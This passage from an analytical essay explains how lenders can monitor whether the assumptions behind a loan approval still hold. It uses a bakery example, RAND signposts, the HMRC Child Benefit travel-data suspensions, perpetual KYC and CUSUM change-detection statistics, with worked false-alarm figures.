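The June change affects only one of these signals. Total receipts stay at about £40,000, the bakery takes on no new debt, and its company register entry doesn't change. But the June ledger, which arrives in early July, shows one buyer with 60% of sales, twice the threshold. The lender learns of the change after about one month instead of nine. The receipts signal responds slowly to the later fall to £35,000 a month. Using average figures, the three-month mean is £38,300 in September, £36,700 in October and £35,000 in November, so it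 crosses the threshold almost five months after the buyer-share alert.

The expiry time covers the case where no ledger arrives. Suppose the bakery's accounting software stops sending ledgers in May. Nobody would see a breach in June, but the assumption lapses 45 days after the last ledger. The lender then treats the largest buyer's share as unknown, and the agent can no longer raise the limit on its own.

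Without an entry in the last column, an alert may achieve as little as Nationwide's early warnings about Customer A.

### Signposts and safety performance indicators

The US Army faced a similar problem when it tried to plan up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the method that the research organisation RAND developed for it. Planners list a plan's assumptions about the future and keep those whose failure would force significant changes to the plan. They work out which of these could plausibly fail and define signposts for them. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in how vulnerable an assumption is. Planners also choose actions to protect each vulnerable assumption and to prepare for its failure.

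A lender can adapt the test of importance by asking whether it would have approved the bakery on the same terms if the statement had been false. If it would have, the statement doesn't belong in the table.

To illustrate a signpost, Dewar and colleagues retell a story about the oil company Shell, which was considering a very expensive platform in the Troll gas field. The plan depended on gas prices holding. Shell's planners worried that if relations with the Soviet Union improved, European countries would drop an informal agreement that limited Soviet supplies to 35% of their oil and gas markets. So they watched for reformers who might rise to power in Moscow, including Mikhail Gorbachev, which gave them a warning well before prices could move. The bakery's table could also include an early signpost, such as the largest buyer reaching 25% of sales. The approval would still stand then, but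 the lender could start asking for ledgers more often.

RAND wanted signposts to be unambiguous and not staged to mislead. Both conditions matter in finance. A fraudster can easily enter a false turnover on a form, but faking a year of payments from real buyers is harder.

The evidence for the method is modest. The Shell story is a single success told afterwards, and Dewar and colleagues concede that no short-term test can prove a planning method works. They judged theirs by whether planners found it useful. The case for writing assumptions down is stronger. RAND's later book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making. Barclays similarly lost sight of its original assumptions about Stunt & Co.

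Leveson (2015) brought RAND's idea into safety engineering in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*. For each indicator, the engineer records the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it fails. If the list gets too long, RAND drops the assumptions with the lowest risk, which is roughly their importance multiplied by the probability that they fail. Leveson distrusts such probabilities, because investigations of major accidents often find that somebody had identified the hazard and dismissed it as too unlikely. She therefore argues that any assumption that could fail during the system's life should get serious attention.

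RAND's rule seems more practical for a lender. A lender with thousands of similar clients can estimate how often an assumption fails, which engineers usually can't do for a new spacecraft. Long lists can also be unhelpful. Before it lost the space shuttle Columbia, NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month, and according to Leveson, none of them helped predict the accident. But a lender should keep Leveson's objection in mind for rare failures with very large losses, where its records contain few or no examples.

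Developers of self-driving vehicles have a closer equivalent to the bakery's table. They write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, with evidence for each claim. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) explains how the UL 4600 safety standard requires developers to keep testing that argument once vehicles are on the road. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. A claim can also be false while its indicator stays within bounds.

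The standard distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes, from leading ones, such as unexpected emergency stops, and does not let developers rely on lagging indicators alone. In lending, a missed payment is a lagging indicator, and the buyer's share of sales is a leading one. Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators that check the other indicators, such as one that would flag any loss that occurred without a warning from the lower-level measurements. A lender could likewise flag any default that occurred without a warning. The proposal is early work on self-driving vehicles, and nobody has shown how well it would work in a bank.

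### What each source misses

The sales ledger is the only source in the table that shows the June change. A lender that doesn't receive monthly ledgers would have to rely on other sources, each of which has gaps.

The client is the cheapest source. Someone who loses a job or takes on a partner knows before any database records the change. But clients forget, don't realise that a change matters, or have a reason to keep quiet. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), most fraud and error in Child Benefit, a payment to 6.9 million British families, happens because claimants haven't reported a change. After a claim for a newborn, the tax authority may have no further contact with the family until the child is 16. The bakery's owner might see a contract with a large hotel group as good news and never think of it as a risk.

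EY's *Reassessing know your customer refresh* describes "negative consent", in which a bank shows clients the details it holds and treats them as confirmed if the clients don't change them. This method is common in retail banking and costs almost nothing, but the bank cannot tell a client who has nothing to report from one who ignored the message.

Company registers record directors, owners, annual accounts and insolvencies. They are useful for the fourth row of the bakery's table but not the second, because they don't list a company's customers. Companies also file many changes late, and annual accounts describe a period that ended months earlier.

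Credit bureaus collect what lenders report to them, so an alert would reveal a new bank loan to the bakery, but not a loan from a relative, a debt to a flour supplier or the loss of a buyer. Bureau data can also be unreliable for checking other kinds of facts. HMRC has looked at credit-reference data, among other sources, to check whether benefit claimants still live in Britain. The National Audit Office reports that by June 2026 HMRC had found no further source that reliably improved this check.

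Account flows come closest to showing what the ledger shows. If the bakery's buyers pay by bank transfer, the payers' names would show that one of them now provides 60% of receipts. A monitor that only totals receipts would not detect this in June, even with the statistical alarms described in the next section. Names can also mislead, because a card processor that pays in a whole day's shop takings looks like one very large buyer. A bank sees only the accounts it holds or has permission to read, so a client that moves half its banking elsewhere appears to have shrunk.

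Adverse media, meaning news that links a client to crime, insolvency or other trouble, prompted Barclays to review Stunt & Co in 2016. But newspapers are unlikely to report that a wholesale bakery has a new main customer, and searches for common names bring up stories about other people. Ten outlets that repeat one agency report count as only one piece of evidence.

A firm can miss a change even when it has the right source. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), a vendor-linked proposal for checking merchants, cites a 2021 US sanctions case against the payment processor BitPay. BitPay screened its merchants but not the location data it held about their buyers. A lender filling in the signal column should therefore name the exact field its software will read.

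Regulators allow firms to combine sources. The law firm CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* says the draft's sources include official registers, commercial data providers, the client and other regulated firms. The draft also lists events that should start a review, including changes in ownership, unusual transactions, adverse media and changes in business activity. A change in business activity comes closest to describing the bakery in June, but no vendor sells a ready-made feed for it, so the lender still has to define it as a buyer's share of sales.

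In RAND's method, one signpost can trigger monitoring of another, which can keep costs down. A lender could scan payers' names for all its clients and request a ledger only from those that get more than 30% of their receipts from one payer.

### How many alerts are right

Suppose a lender has 100,000 clients and a risk assumption fails for 5% of them in a year. Its triggers flag 80% of those clients and 10% of the rest. The lender gets alerts for 4,000 of the 5,000 clients whose assumptions failed, misses the other 1,000, and gets false alerts for 9,500 clients whose assumptions still hold. About 30% of the 13,500 alerts are correct.

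If π is the share of clients who change, s the share of changes that the triggers catch and f the share of unchanged clients on whom they fire, then the proportion of alerts that are right is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

| Triggers | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4,000 | 9,500 | 30% | 1,000 |
| Fire on only 5% of unchanged clients | 4,000 | 4,750 | 46% | 1,000 |
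| Catch 90% of changes | 4,500 | 9,500 | 32% | 500 |
| As above, but only 1% of clients change | 800 | 9,900 | 7% | 200 |

Most alerts are false because unchanged clients outnumber changed ones by 19 to 1. Halving the false-alarm rate therefore raises the proportion of correct alerts much more than catching more changes does. The last row applies to rare events such as a new sanctions listing, where even a good trigger produces mostly false alerts.

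A trigger can be worth having even if 70% of its alerts are false. If checking an alert costs £150, as a review did in the previous section, the lender pays about £510 for each client it finds whose circumstances have changed, compared with £3,000 if it reviews clients at random. These figures assume that a false alert costs only the £150 check. If the lender freezes accounts before checking them, 9,500 clients a year lose access to their money even though their circumstances haven't changed.

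The false-alarm rate also needs a time period. A trigger that fires on 1% of unchanged clients each month will fire at least once on about 11% of them over a year if the months are independent. At 5% a month, the yearly figure would be about 46%.

Combining triggers involves a trade-off between missed changes and false alerts. Suppose 5,000 of a lender's 100,000 clients have changed, and two independent triggers each catch half of the changes and fire on 5% of unchanged clients. If the lender acts when either trigger fires, it catches 3,750 changes but gets 9,263 false alerts. If it requires both, it gets only 238 false alerts, and 84% of its alerts are right, but it catches just 1,250 changes. A sensible compromise is to let either trigger start an inexpensive check and to require both before any action that hurts the client.

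Independence between sources is hard to achieve. Two vendors that copy the same company register will repeat its mistakes, so their agreement doesn't help confirm the data. Leveson gives the example of the blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, whose backup units shared a flaw that could disable them all at once.

### When a feed goes quiet

In the example, 86,500 clients set off no alert during the year, and 1,000 of them have changed. A client with no alert therefore has a 1.2% chance of having changed, down from 5%. The lower figure is useful, but it depends on the feed having checked the client.

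Now suppose that the data vendor fails to match a quarter of the clients, perhaps because their names are spelled differently in its files. The triggers catch 3,000 changes instead of 4,000, false alerts fall from 9,500 to 7,125, and missed changes double to 2,000. Because 30% of alerts are still correct, a lender that tracks only the share of alerts that are correct would not notice the problem. For an unmatched client, the absence of an alert gives no information, so the chance of a change is still 5%.

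People can also rely on an alarm that somebody has switched off. Leveson notes that maintenance work had disabled the air traffic controller's audible collision warning when two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. The controller didn't know this, so the silence seemed normal. A controller who knew could have watched the screen more closely.

The remedy is to store two dates for each client and source: the last time the source reported a change and the last time it successfully checked the client. The software can then distinguish "checked and unchanged" from "not checked". EY advises banks to assess the origin, reliability and coverage of outside data before they rely on event triggers. Coverage can change after that assessment, so the lender needs to keep measuring it. The lender can track the share of clients the vendor matches and the number of alerts each week. It can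 also count how many known events, such as last month's insolvencies among its own borrowers, reached it through the feed.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and two colleagues, 2026) offers a way to quantify confidence in a claim. If a claim has passed r checks and failed s, its belief score is r/(r + s + 2) and its uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). Ten monthly ledgers with no buyer above 30% give a belief of 83% and an uncertainty of 17%. A missing ledger adds to neither r nor s, so it can't raise the belief score.

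Those ten ledgers would still support a belief of 83% a year after the feed stopped. Herd and Heinemann suggest that slowly updated indicators may need less weight between updates, so that stale evidence doesn't dominate. If a lender halved the weight of each ledger every month, ten consecutive good ledgers would give a belief of 50%, and two missing months would cut it to 20%. The expiry column also limits the influence of old evidence, but more crudely. The method was tested in a simulation of a vehicle detecting traffic cones, so the right rate of decay for credit files is unknown.

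### Child benefit and the missing return flights

In 2025 HMRC suspended Child Benefit for about 23,800 families after flight records suggested they had left Britain. Around 14,400 of them turned out to be entitled to the benefit, according to figures HMRC's chief executive sent to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). Software matched the records, but HMRC says its staff made each decision to suspend payments, and AI agents played no part.

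HMRC estimated that fraud and error in Child Benefit cost £270 million in 2024–25, and families who move abroad without reporting it are among the main causes. In a 2024 pilot, it sent the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, which compared them with airline data and returned 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The Home Office had warned that these data couldn't establish residence on their own, so experienced HMRC staff first checked payroll tax records for signs of a current British job, which removed 527 people. HMRC suspended payments to the 3,656 people it went on to investigate and found that 61% of them were ineligible.

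According to the National Audit Office, HMRC then changed the process in three ways for the full rollout:

- It dropped the payroll check at the start. The experienced staff were not available in time, and HMRC thought the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them.
- It sent anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.
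- The travel records now went back five years instead of one. HMRC had not planned this and did not notice at first, because the share of claimants who matched was about the same as in the pilot.

The airline data recorded an intention to travel, so a family that cancelled a holiday at the last minute could look as if it had emigrated. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one family never boarded because a child had a seizure at the departure gate. Other people flew out and came home by ferry or train, which the flight data didn't cover. People in Northern Ireland could fly back to Dublin and cross the land border. Some enquiries concerned children born after the family had supposedly left. Of the 826 claimants investigated in Northern Ireland, 744 (90%) were eligible.

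In RAND's terms, a missing return flight is an ambiguous signpost. Under UL 4600, a safety performance indicator that crosses its threshold makes a claim false, but a missing return flight does not make the claim "this family lives in Britain" false. Unlike the bakery's ledger, which measures the assumption itself, the travel data measured something that often goes along with it, so HMRC needed a second source before it acted.

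Of the families HMRC's trigger flagged, 39% were ineligible, compared with 30% in the worked example and roughly 50% in HMRC's other Child Benefit enquiries. The trigger was therefore not unusually inaccurate, and most of the harm came from stopping payments before asking families about their eligibility. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout, and some claimants told journalists of distress, demands for repayment and a sudden loss of income. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

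The final figure of 39% ineligible also took months to emerge. By December 2025, HMRC had closed about 13,800 cases and found only 8% of them ineligible. By February the figure was 41%. HMRC had cleared eligible families first, often from payroll records, and took longer to confirm that the others were ineligible. An organisation that judges a trigger by its first closed cases could easily scrap a good one or, if ineligible cases close first, keep a bad one.

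HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October and brought back a simpler payroll check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. When it restarted in March 2026, it opened 50 cases a week at first. It gave families a month to reply before suspending payments, added ferry and rail records, and excluded Northern Irish claimants who had travelled to Ireland. By late July it had closed about 650 of almost 4,100 new cases and found the claimant ineligible in almost half of those it closed. That share may still change, given what happened in the first rollout.

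The National Audit Office (NAO) found that HMRC had put nobody in overall charge of the exercise, and that staff at a workshop had agreed to drop the payroll check without a formal risk assessment. The NAO still encouraged HMRC to keep trying such methods. The first rollout saved an estimated £60 million, although HMRC had expected £128 million in the first year.

Marks now proposes to use a longer travel period deliberately, with a safeguard against enquiries into absences that ended before the family's award began. Any event trigger needs the same safeguard, because a signal from before the approval can't show that the client has changed since, though it might show that the approval was wrong from the start.

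### Perpetual KYC

The financial industry usually calls customer due diligence "know your customer", or KYC. Perpetual KYC replaces scheduled client checks with continuous monitoring of registers, transactions, news and other sources, so a review starts when something changes. It applies event triggers to the whole client base, usually with rules and statistical models, although vendors increasingly add AI.

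Its advocates promise faster detection at a lower cost. *Always-On Compliance* (Romeo, 2025) cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that automation can cut the cost of KYC by 60% to 80%. For a medium-sized bank, that would save $14.4 million a year on corporate clients and $13.2 million on retail ones. In *Perpetual KYC* (Romeo, 2026), an executive at the consultancy Capgemini says early adopters report a 70% reduction in their investigation backlogs.

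Both firms sell advice on such projects, and Capgemini offers banks a test environment for them. Neither article gives a sample, a baseline or a method for the figures. More importantly, neither figure measures whether the banks found more of the clients who had changed. A bank can shrink its backlog by making its triggers less sensitive. In the worked example, 70% fewer alerts would mean 4,050 instead of 13,500. The lender could reach that number with triggers that caught only half of all changes and produced 1,550 false alerts, but it would then miss 2,500 changed clients instead of 1,000. Leveson describes a similar change at the Bhopal chemical plant before the 1984 disaster. When the plant turned off the refrigeration of a dangerous chemical, it raised the threshold of the temperature alarm to match, and so lost its early warning.

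People in the business doubt that monitoring can completely replace fixed reviews. An EY specialist told Romeo that reliable sources for triggers are not widely available and that some countries require periodic reviews anyway. A director at Moody's, which works with banks on these checks, expects banks to keep some periodic reviews because they can never rule out a missed threat. *Distance from the Truth* uses "continuous" to mean a mixture of expiry rules, triggers and scheduled reviews, much like the bakery's table with a fixed review date as a backup.

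Regulators allow this approach but have not endorsed the claims made for it. According to *Provable Compliance* (2026), US guidance from May 2026 again sets no single schedule for updating client information, so an American bank can rely heavily on triggers if they suit its risks. In the EU, the one-year and five-year limits will still apply. CMS reports that the draft EU guidelines do not accept a monitoring tool as proof that monitoring works, so a firm has to show that the tool finds risks and that someone is told about them promptly.

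The draft would also let an early review reset the date of the next periodic one, which the Electronic Money Association (2026), an industry body, supports. This saves work but could leave a change unnoticed for longer. If a new director prompts a review of the bakery's ownership in May, and the lender resets the date for the whole file, the next full review moves from March to May of the following year. The buyer-share assumption would then go unchecked for two more months, even though the early review covered only ownership. A lender with an assumption table can reset the review dates of only the assumptions it has rechecked.

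Independent evidence on perpetual KYC is scarce. The Child Benefit audit is a rare outside examination of large-scale event-triggered checks, but it concerns a government benefit rather than banking. It also can't show how many families abroad the travel data missed, because HMRC investigated only families the data had flagged.

A bank could measure this for its own clients by running its triggers on everyone and fully reviewing 2,000 clients chosen at random, whether or not they had set off an alert. If 5% had changed, the reviews would find about 100 changed clients. The share of those clients that the triggers had already flagged would estimate the catch rate, to within about eight percentage points if the true rate were 80%. At £150 each, the reviews would cost £300,000, a small part of the savings that PwC promises.

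## Detecting a change in one client's behaviour

The lender's receipts trigger fires when the bakery's three-month average falls below £36,000. After the drop in September, it fires in November. However, the bakery's receipts normally vary by about £5,000 from month to month, so the average would be below the threshold in about 8% of months even if its business had not changed. A lender with 100,000 similar clients would find about 8,300 unchanged ones below their thresholds every month.

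Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. Observations arrive one at a time, and after each one the method either raises an alarm or waits for more evidence. A more sensitive method detects a change sooner but raises more false alarms. Rule-based monitoring software can run these methods without a language model. The evidence for them comes mostly from proofs and simulations, and much less from banks.

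### The CUSUM rule

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace the field back to factory inspection in the 1920s and 1930s. Early control charts raised an alarm whenever a single measurement fell outside fixed limits. They ignored all the earlier measurements, so they could take a very long time to reveal a small change. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence instead. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running score:

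S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h.

Here x_t is the number of standard deviations between the latest observation and normal, counted as positive in the direction that worries the lender. The rule subtracts an allowance k each time, so the score tends to fall back when the variation is ordinary. The threshold h sets how much evidence the lender wants before it acts.

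The score can't fall below zero. Without that floor, a client with ten good years behind it would need a long run of bad months before its score rose above zero. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows the same problem in simulations of another type of detector, where a long clean history slowed detection and restarting the detector largely removed the delay.

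*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the usual advice, which is to set k to half the shift that the user wants to catch. Suppose receipts follow a normal distribution, and a changed bakery's receipts average one standard deviation less than before. The likelihood of a month's figure x for a changed bakery, divided by its likelihood for an unchanged one, then has the logarithm −(x − 1)²/2 + x²/2 = x − 0.5. With k = 0.5, each month therefore adds this logarithm to S, and S is the sum since whichever starting month gives the largest total.

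Among methods that run for at least γ observations on average before a false alarm, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay in detecting a change. The worst case covers every possible date of the change and every possible history before it. Lorden used this criterion in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971) and proved that CUSUM approaches the shortest possible delay as γ grows. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM achieves the shortest delay for every γ.

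Both results assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the change, and a lender's data never quite meet these assumptions. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) also points out that the worst case is a pessimistic standard. When Halme and Koivunen simulated a shift of half a standard deviation, CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, but some other methods were faster if the change came later.

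### The bakery's score

From September the bakery receives £36,000, £34,000, £35,000, £33,000, £37,000, £34,000 and £32,000. The lender measures each month's shortfall from £40,000 in units of £5,000, and uses k = 0.5 and h = 4. The score is zero at the end of August.

| Month | Receipts | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | £36,000 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| October | £34,000 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| November | £35,000 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
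| December | £33,000 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| January | £37,000 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| February | £34,000 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| March | £32,000 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

The alarm comes in the seventh month, no earlier than the annual review. The bakery's delay is typical. According to tables published by the software company SAS, a CUSUM chart with these settings needs an average of 8.4 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The score rises by about half a point a month on average, so it takes about eight months to reach 4.

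In return, the lender gets far fewer false alarms. For an unchanged client, this chart gives one every 335 months on average. To match that rate by judging each month separately, the lender would have to flag only months at least 2.75 standard deviations below normal, and the changed bakery would take 25 months on average to produce one.

*Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution* (Mei, 2006) reverses the usual design problem by fixing the delay the user can accept and then minimising false alarms. If the lender wanted to catch the bakery's decline in about four and a half months, it would need a threshold of 2. Each unchanged client would then cause a false alarm every 39 months on average, which is about 2,600 false alarms a month across 100,000 clients.

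Large changes are much easier to detect. If the buyer who provides 60% of receipts leaves, the bakery's monthly total falls to £16,000. That is 4.8 standard deviations below normal, so the score reaches 4.3 and triggers the alarm after one month.

### Why weekly data doesn't help much

Checking the bakery's receipts every week instead of every month would take almost exactly as long to detect its decline. If a month is treated as four weeks and the weeks are assumed to be independent, average weekly receipts fall from £10,000 to £8,750, with a standard deviation of £2,500. The shift is therefore half a standard deviation, for which k should be 0.25. According to SAS's tables, a threshold of 8 then gives an average of 184 months between false alarms and a delay of 7.2 months. A threshold of 10 raises these figures to 518 months and 9.2 months. A weekly chart with the same false-alarm rate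 as the monthly one would fall between these two and take a little over eight months to detect the decline.

A week of the bakery's receipts contains only a quarter as much evidence as a month. Halme and Koivunen give the shortest achievable delay, for a low false-alarm rate, as roughly log(γ)/I observations, where I is the average evidence in one observation after the change. For a normal distribution whose average moves by δ standard deviations, I is δ²/2. That is 0.5 for a month of receipts and 0.125 for a week, so four weekly observations provide as much evidence as one monthly observation. More frequent data removes the wait for the next batch, but the lender still has to wait for the bakery to trade long enough to show a pattern.

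Frequent checks are valuable when one observation is enough to reveal a change. The huge payments into Customer A's nearly inactive account at Nationwide stood out at once, so only the wait for the monthly batch of checks delayed the alert.

More detailed data can also introduce errors. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* describes how the Danish lender Nykredit processes planned payments between 2 and 4 a.m., with all outgoing payments before the incoming ones. An account can look badly overdrawn for an hour although nothing is wrong, so the researchers used only the balance at the end of each banking day.

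Studies of real borrowers rarely report detection delays. An exception is *Real-Time Early-Default Detection Using Streaming Machine Learning with Multi-Source Behavioral Signals* (2026), which uses nine months of data from 2.7 million consumer loan accounts on one digital lending platform. It compares a conventional model trained on monthly totals with a streaming machine-learning model that updates with every event and uses a seven-day window. At the same false-positive rate, the streaming model raised alerts an average of 9.2 days earlier. A three-day window gave noisy alerts, and a fourteen-day window gave late ones.

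If the conventional model scored accounts once a month, the next score would have come about 15 days after a warning sign, on average. More frequent scoring alone could then explain a gain of 9.2 days. The study also measures time from the first missed payment, which may come long after the borrower's circumstances changed. It is weak evidence in any case, because several of its references are unrelated to the claims they are cited for, including a paper on testing operating-system software cited for a claim about borrowers' login habits.

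### False alarms across 100,000 clients

An average of 335 months between false alarms is acceptable for one client, but a lender with 100,000 unchanged clients would get about 300 false alarms a month. A bank that looks for money laundering also cares about increases, so it would run a second chart in the other direction. With the same settings, SAS's table for two-sided charts gives an average of 168 observations between false alarms, or about 600 false alarms a month for the same number of clients. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. The figures below are for the one-sided chart with k = 0.5.

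| Threshold h | Months between false alarms for one client | False alarms a month per 100,000 clients | Average delay, receipts down £5,000 | Average delay, receipts down £15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 850 | 6.4 months | 1.8 months |
| 4 | 335 | 298 | 8.4 months | 2.2 months |
| 5 | 931 | 107 | 10.4 months | 2.6 months |
| 6 | 2,553 | 39 | 12.4 months | 3.0 months |

Each extra point on the threshold divides the number of false alarms by about 2.7 and adds two months to the delay in detecting the smaller fall. Cutting false alarms a hundredfold would therefore add about nine months for the smaller fall, but less than two for the larger one. A high threshold therefore suits a lender that worries mainly about sudden collapses.

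Another option is to rank the clients and investigate as many as staff have time for. The CUSUM score gives one possible ranking, but it ignores how common changes are. A method from the 1960s by the mathematician Albert Shiryaev takes that into account by calculating the probability that a client has already changed. If ρ is the chance of a change in any month, the odds of a change are updated as follows:

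new odds = (old odds + ρ)/(1 − ρ) × e^(x − 0.5).

Suppose 5% of clients change in this way each year, so ρ is about 0.0042, and the odds for the bakery are zero at the end of August. The probability that it has changed is then 4% in November, 21% in February and 44% in March. Even in the month when CUSUM raises its alarm, a run of bad months is slightly more likely than a lasting decline.

A check can be worthwhile without more evidence. At the earlier figures of £150 for a check and £4,000 for a year's unnoticed change, the lender should check when the probability of a change is above 3.75%, if the change would otherwise go unnoticed for another year. The bakery reaches that level in November, but its annual review is only four months away. An immediate check would save only a third as much, so the lender might as well wait for the review. For a client on a three-year cycle, the check would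 be worthwhile. The lender saves the most with its limited time by ranking clients by the probability of a change multiplied by the potential loss.

### Controlling the share of false alerts

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the alarms a lender reports. Halme and Koivunen describe a simple way to control it with Shiryaev's method. If the lender flags only clients whose probability of change is at least 90%, no more than 10% of the flags should be false on average. This works only if the assumed change rate and the model of receipts are right.

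A second approach doesn't need a change rate. For each client, the lender calculates how often an unchanged client would have a CUSUM score at least as high as that client's. It then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once, which sets a stricter cut-off when few clients look suspicious. With 100,000 clients and a target of 10%, the procedure can flag 400 clients together if each has a score that at most one unchanged client in 2,500 would reach. On the bakery's chart, that is a score of about 7, which a firm with the same decline would take over a year to reach.

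Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, attribute this combination to Gandy and Lau and note that it controls the false discovery rate at each fixed date if clients are independent. This control is lost if the lender chooses the date after seeing the data. Even if no client ever changes, any method with a finite average time between false alarms will eventually raise one. A lender that reports as soon as this happens will report only false alarms, even if a higher threshold delays the report.

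Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose limiting the ratio of the error rate to the expected monitoring time, which they call "error over patience". A lender that accepts 10% false discoveries and expects to monitor for up to 12 months before reporting would set the limit at 0.1/12, or about 0.0083 per month. The guarantee holds whenever the lender decides to report, and under suitable conditions it doesn't require clients to be independent.

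By a rough calculation, this protection would mean that the bakery's lender needed about 20 months of evidence to flag a client with the bakery's decline if it flagged 400 clients together, and almost three years if it flagged that client alone. Ranking is more practical for small changes in monthly data, while formal control suits automatic actions based on daily or hourly data better, such as blocking payments.

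### A total can hide the change

A CUSUM chart of total receipts also misses the bakery's new dominant buyer in June. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) demonstrates this weakness of totals in one of its simulations, where each observation consists of 200 numbers and a detector monitors their combined level. The detector found 443 of 500 changes when all 200 numbers rose by the same amount, but only 34 of 500 when half rose and half fell by that amount. Detectors that compared the numbers individually did equally well in both cases.

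The lender therefore needs to monitor each assumption separately, as in the bakery's assumption table. It doesn't need CUSUM to detect a jump as large as the one in the buyer's share.

For events that either happen or don't, such as a late payment, statisticians use a version called Bernoulli CUSUM. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* traces its first major use outside industry to hospitals, which monitored whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had risen. Suppose a borrower normally pays 5% of its suppliers' invoices late, and the lender wants to know if this rises to 20%. Each late payment adds log(0.20/0.05) = 1.39 to the score, and each punctual one subtracts 0.17. Three late payments in a row take the score from zero past 4, and it takes about eight punctual payments to cancel out one late one.

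### When the baseline absorbs the change

Many monitoring systems compare a client's recent behaviour with their past behaviour. If the comparison period moves forward with time, it gradually fills with the new behaviour after a change. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* notes that once both periods contain only data from after the change, there is no difference left to detect. A detector that keeps no earlier evidence may then never detect the change.

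Suppose the lender compares each month's receipts with the average of the previous six months instead of the £40,000 at approval. If receipts fall to £35,000 in September and stay there, the shortfall is £5,000 in the first month, about £4,200 in the second, and zero by March. The CUSUM score peaks at 1.0 in November and December and then returns to zero. With a twelve-month average, it peaks at 1.75. Both scores stay well below 4, and once the average has fallen to £35,000, the software treats that level as normal.

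Moving baselines are common in fraud detection. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a working system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to pass on stolen funds. A statistical model flags the accounts, and a language model writes explanations for the analysts. One explanation compares the number of transactions in the past 7 days with the number in the past 180. For a client with steady activity, the past 7 days contain 3.9% of the 180-day total. If activity triples and stays at that level, the share rises to 10.8% after a week but is back at 3.9% six months later.

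Stotsky's fraud detector deliberately gives older transactions less weight so that it follows changes in a cardholder's habits. This is reasonable for card fraud, where the bank wants to know whether a payment looks like the cardholder's recent shopping. But a lender that wants to know whether an approval still holds should compare the client with the figures it relied on at approval, and change that baseline only when somebody approves the client again.

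Freezing the baseline is a problem if the lender measured it inaccurately. An average based on 12 months of the bakery's receipts has a standard error of about £1,400. If the bakery's true average was £38,750, the chart would raise a false alarm every 77 months on average instead of every 335. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (2024), which tested a version of CUSUM on simulated data and cancer records, found that such errors were not critical with a decent amount of baseline data. A new client's year of statements isn't enough, so the lender could start with a higher threshold and lower it as evidence accumulates.

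The baseline period can also be abnormal from the start. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (2026), a study of Indian bank data, plots the 24 weeks before the cutoff date for one mule account. The account made unusually rapid or large outward payments in most of those weeks. A detector that used these weeks as its baseline would have had no change to find, so a bank also needs to compare new clients with other clients.

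### Seasons and shared shocks

If the bakery's hotel customers close every winter and receipts drop by £7,500 a month for three months, the score rises by three points each year even though the business hasn't changed. To avoid this, the lender should compare January with a typical January. A CUSUM can handle such patterns, as *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality* (2020) shows with records from a call centre. If the lender has only one winter of a client's records, it can't establish that client's seasonal pattern and would have to use one from similar firms.

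Household accounts have several overlapping cycles. In the Nykredit data, the typical balance jumps on the last banking day of the month, when salaries arrive, and drops on the next banking day as fixed bills go out. The salary jump is smaller at the end of a quarter, and January brings the largest fall of the year. A month can have between 19 and 23 banking days, so counting back a fixed number of days may compare one borrower's payday with the middle of another's month. The researchers solved this by giving the jth of K banking days in month m the position (m − 1) + j/K, so that the last banking day always falls on a whole number.

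A chart based on month-end balances would avoid most of that variation but could also miss the warning signs. One borrower in the Nykredit data had money left at every month-end, and their savings showed no pattern of decline. Daily balances showed that fixed bills took much of each salary on the first banking day, leaving little for emergencies. The borrower defaulted within a year. KeAi's *Integrating credit and debit data for enhanced insights into borrowing behavior* reports that adding debit transactions, which reveal patterns such as spending around payday, also improved predictions of missed card payments in a Norwegian study.

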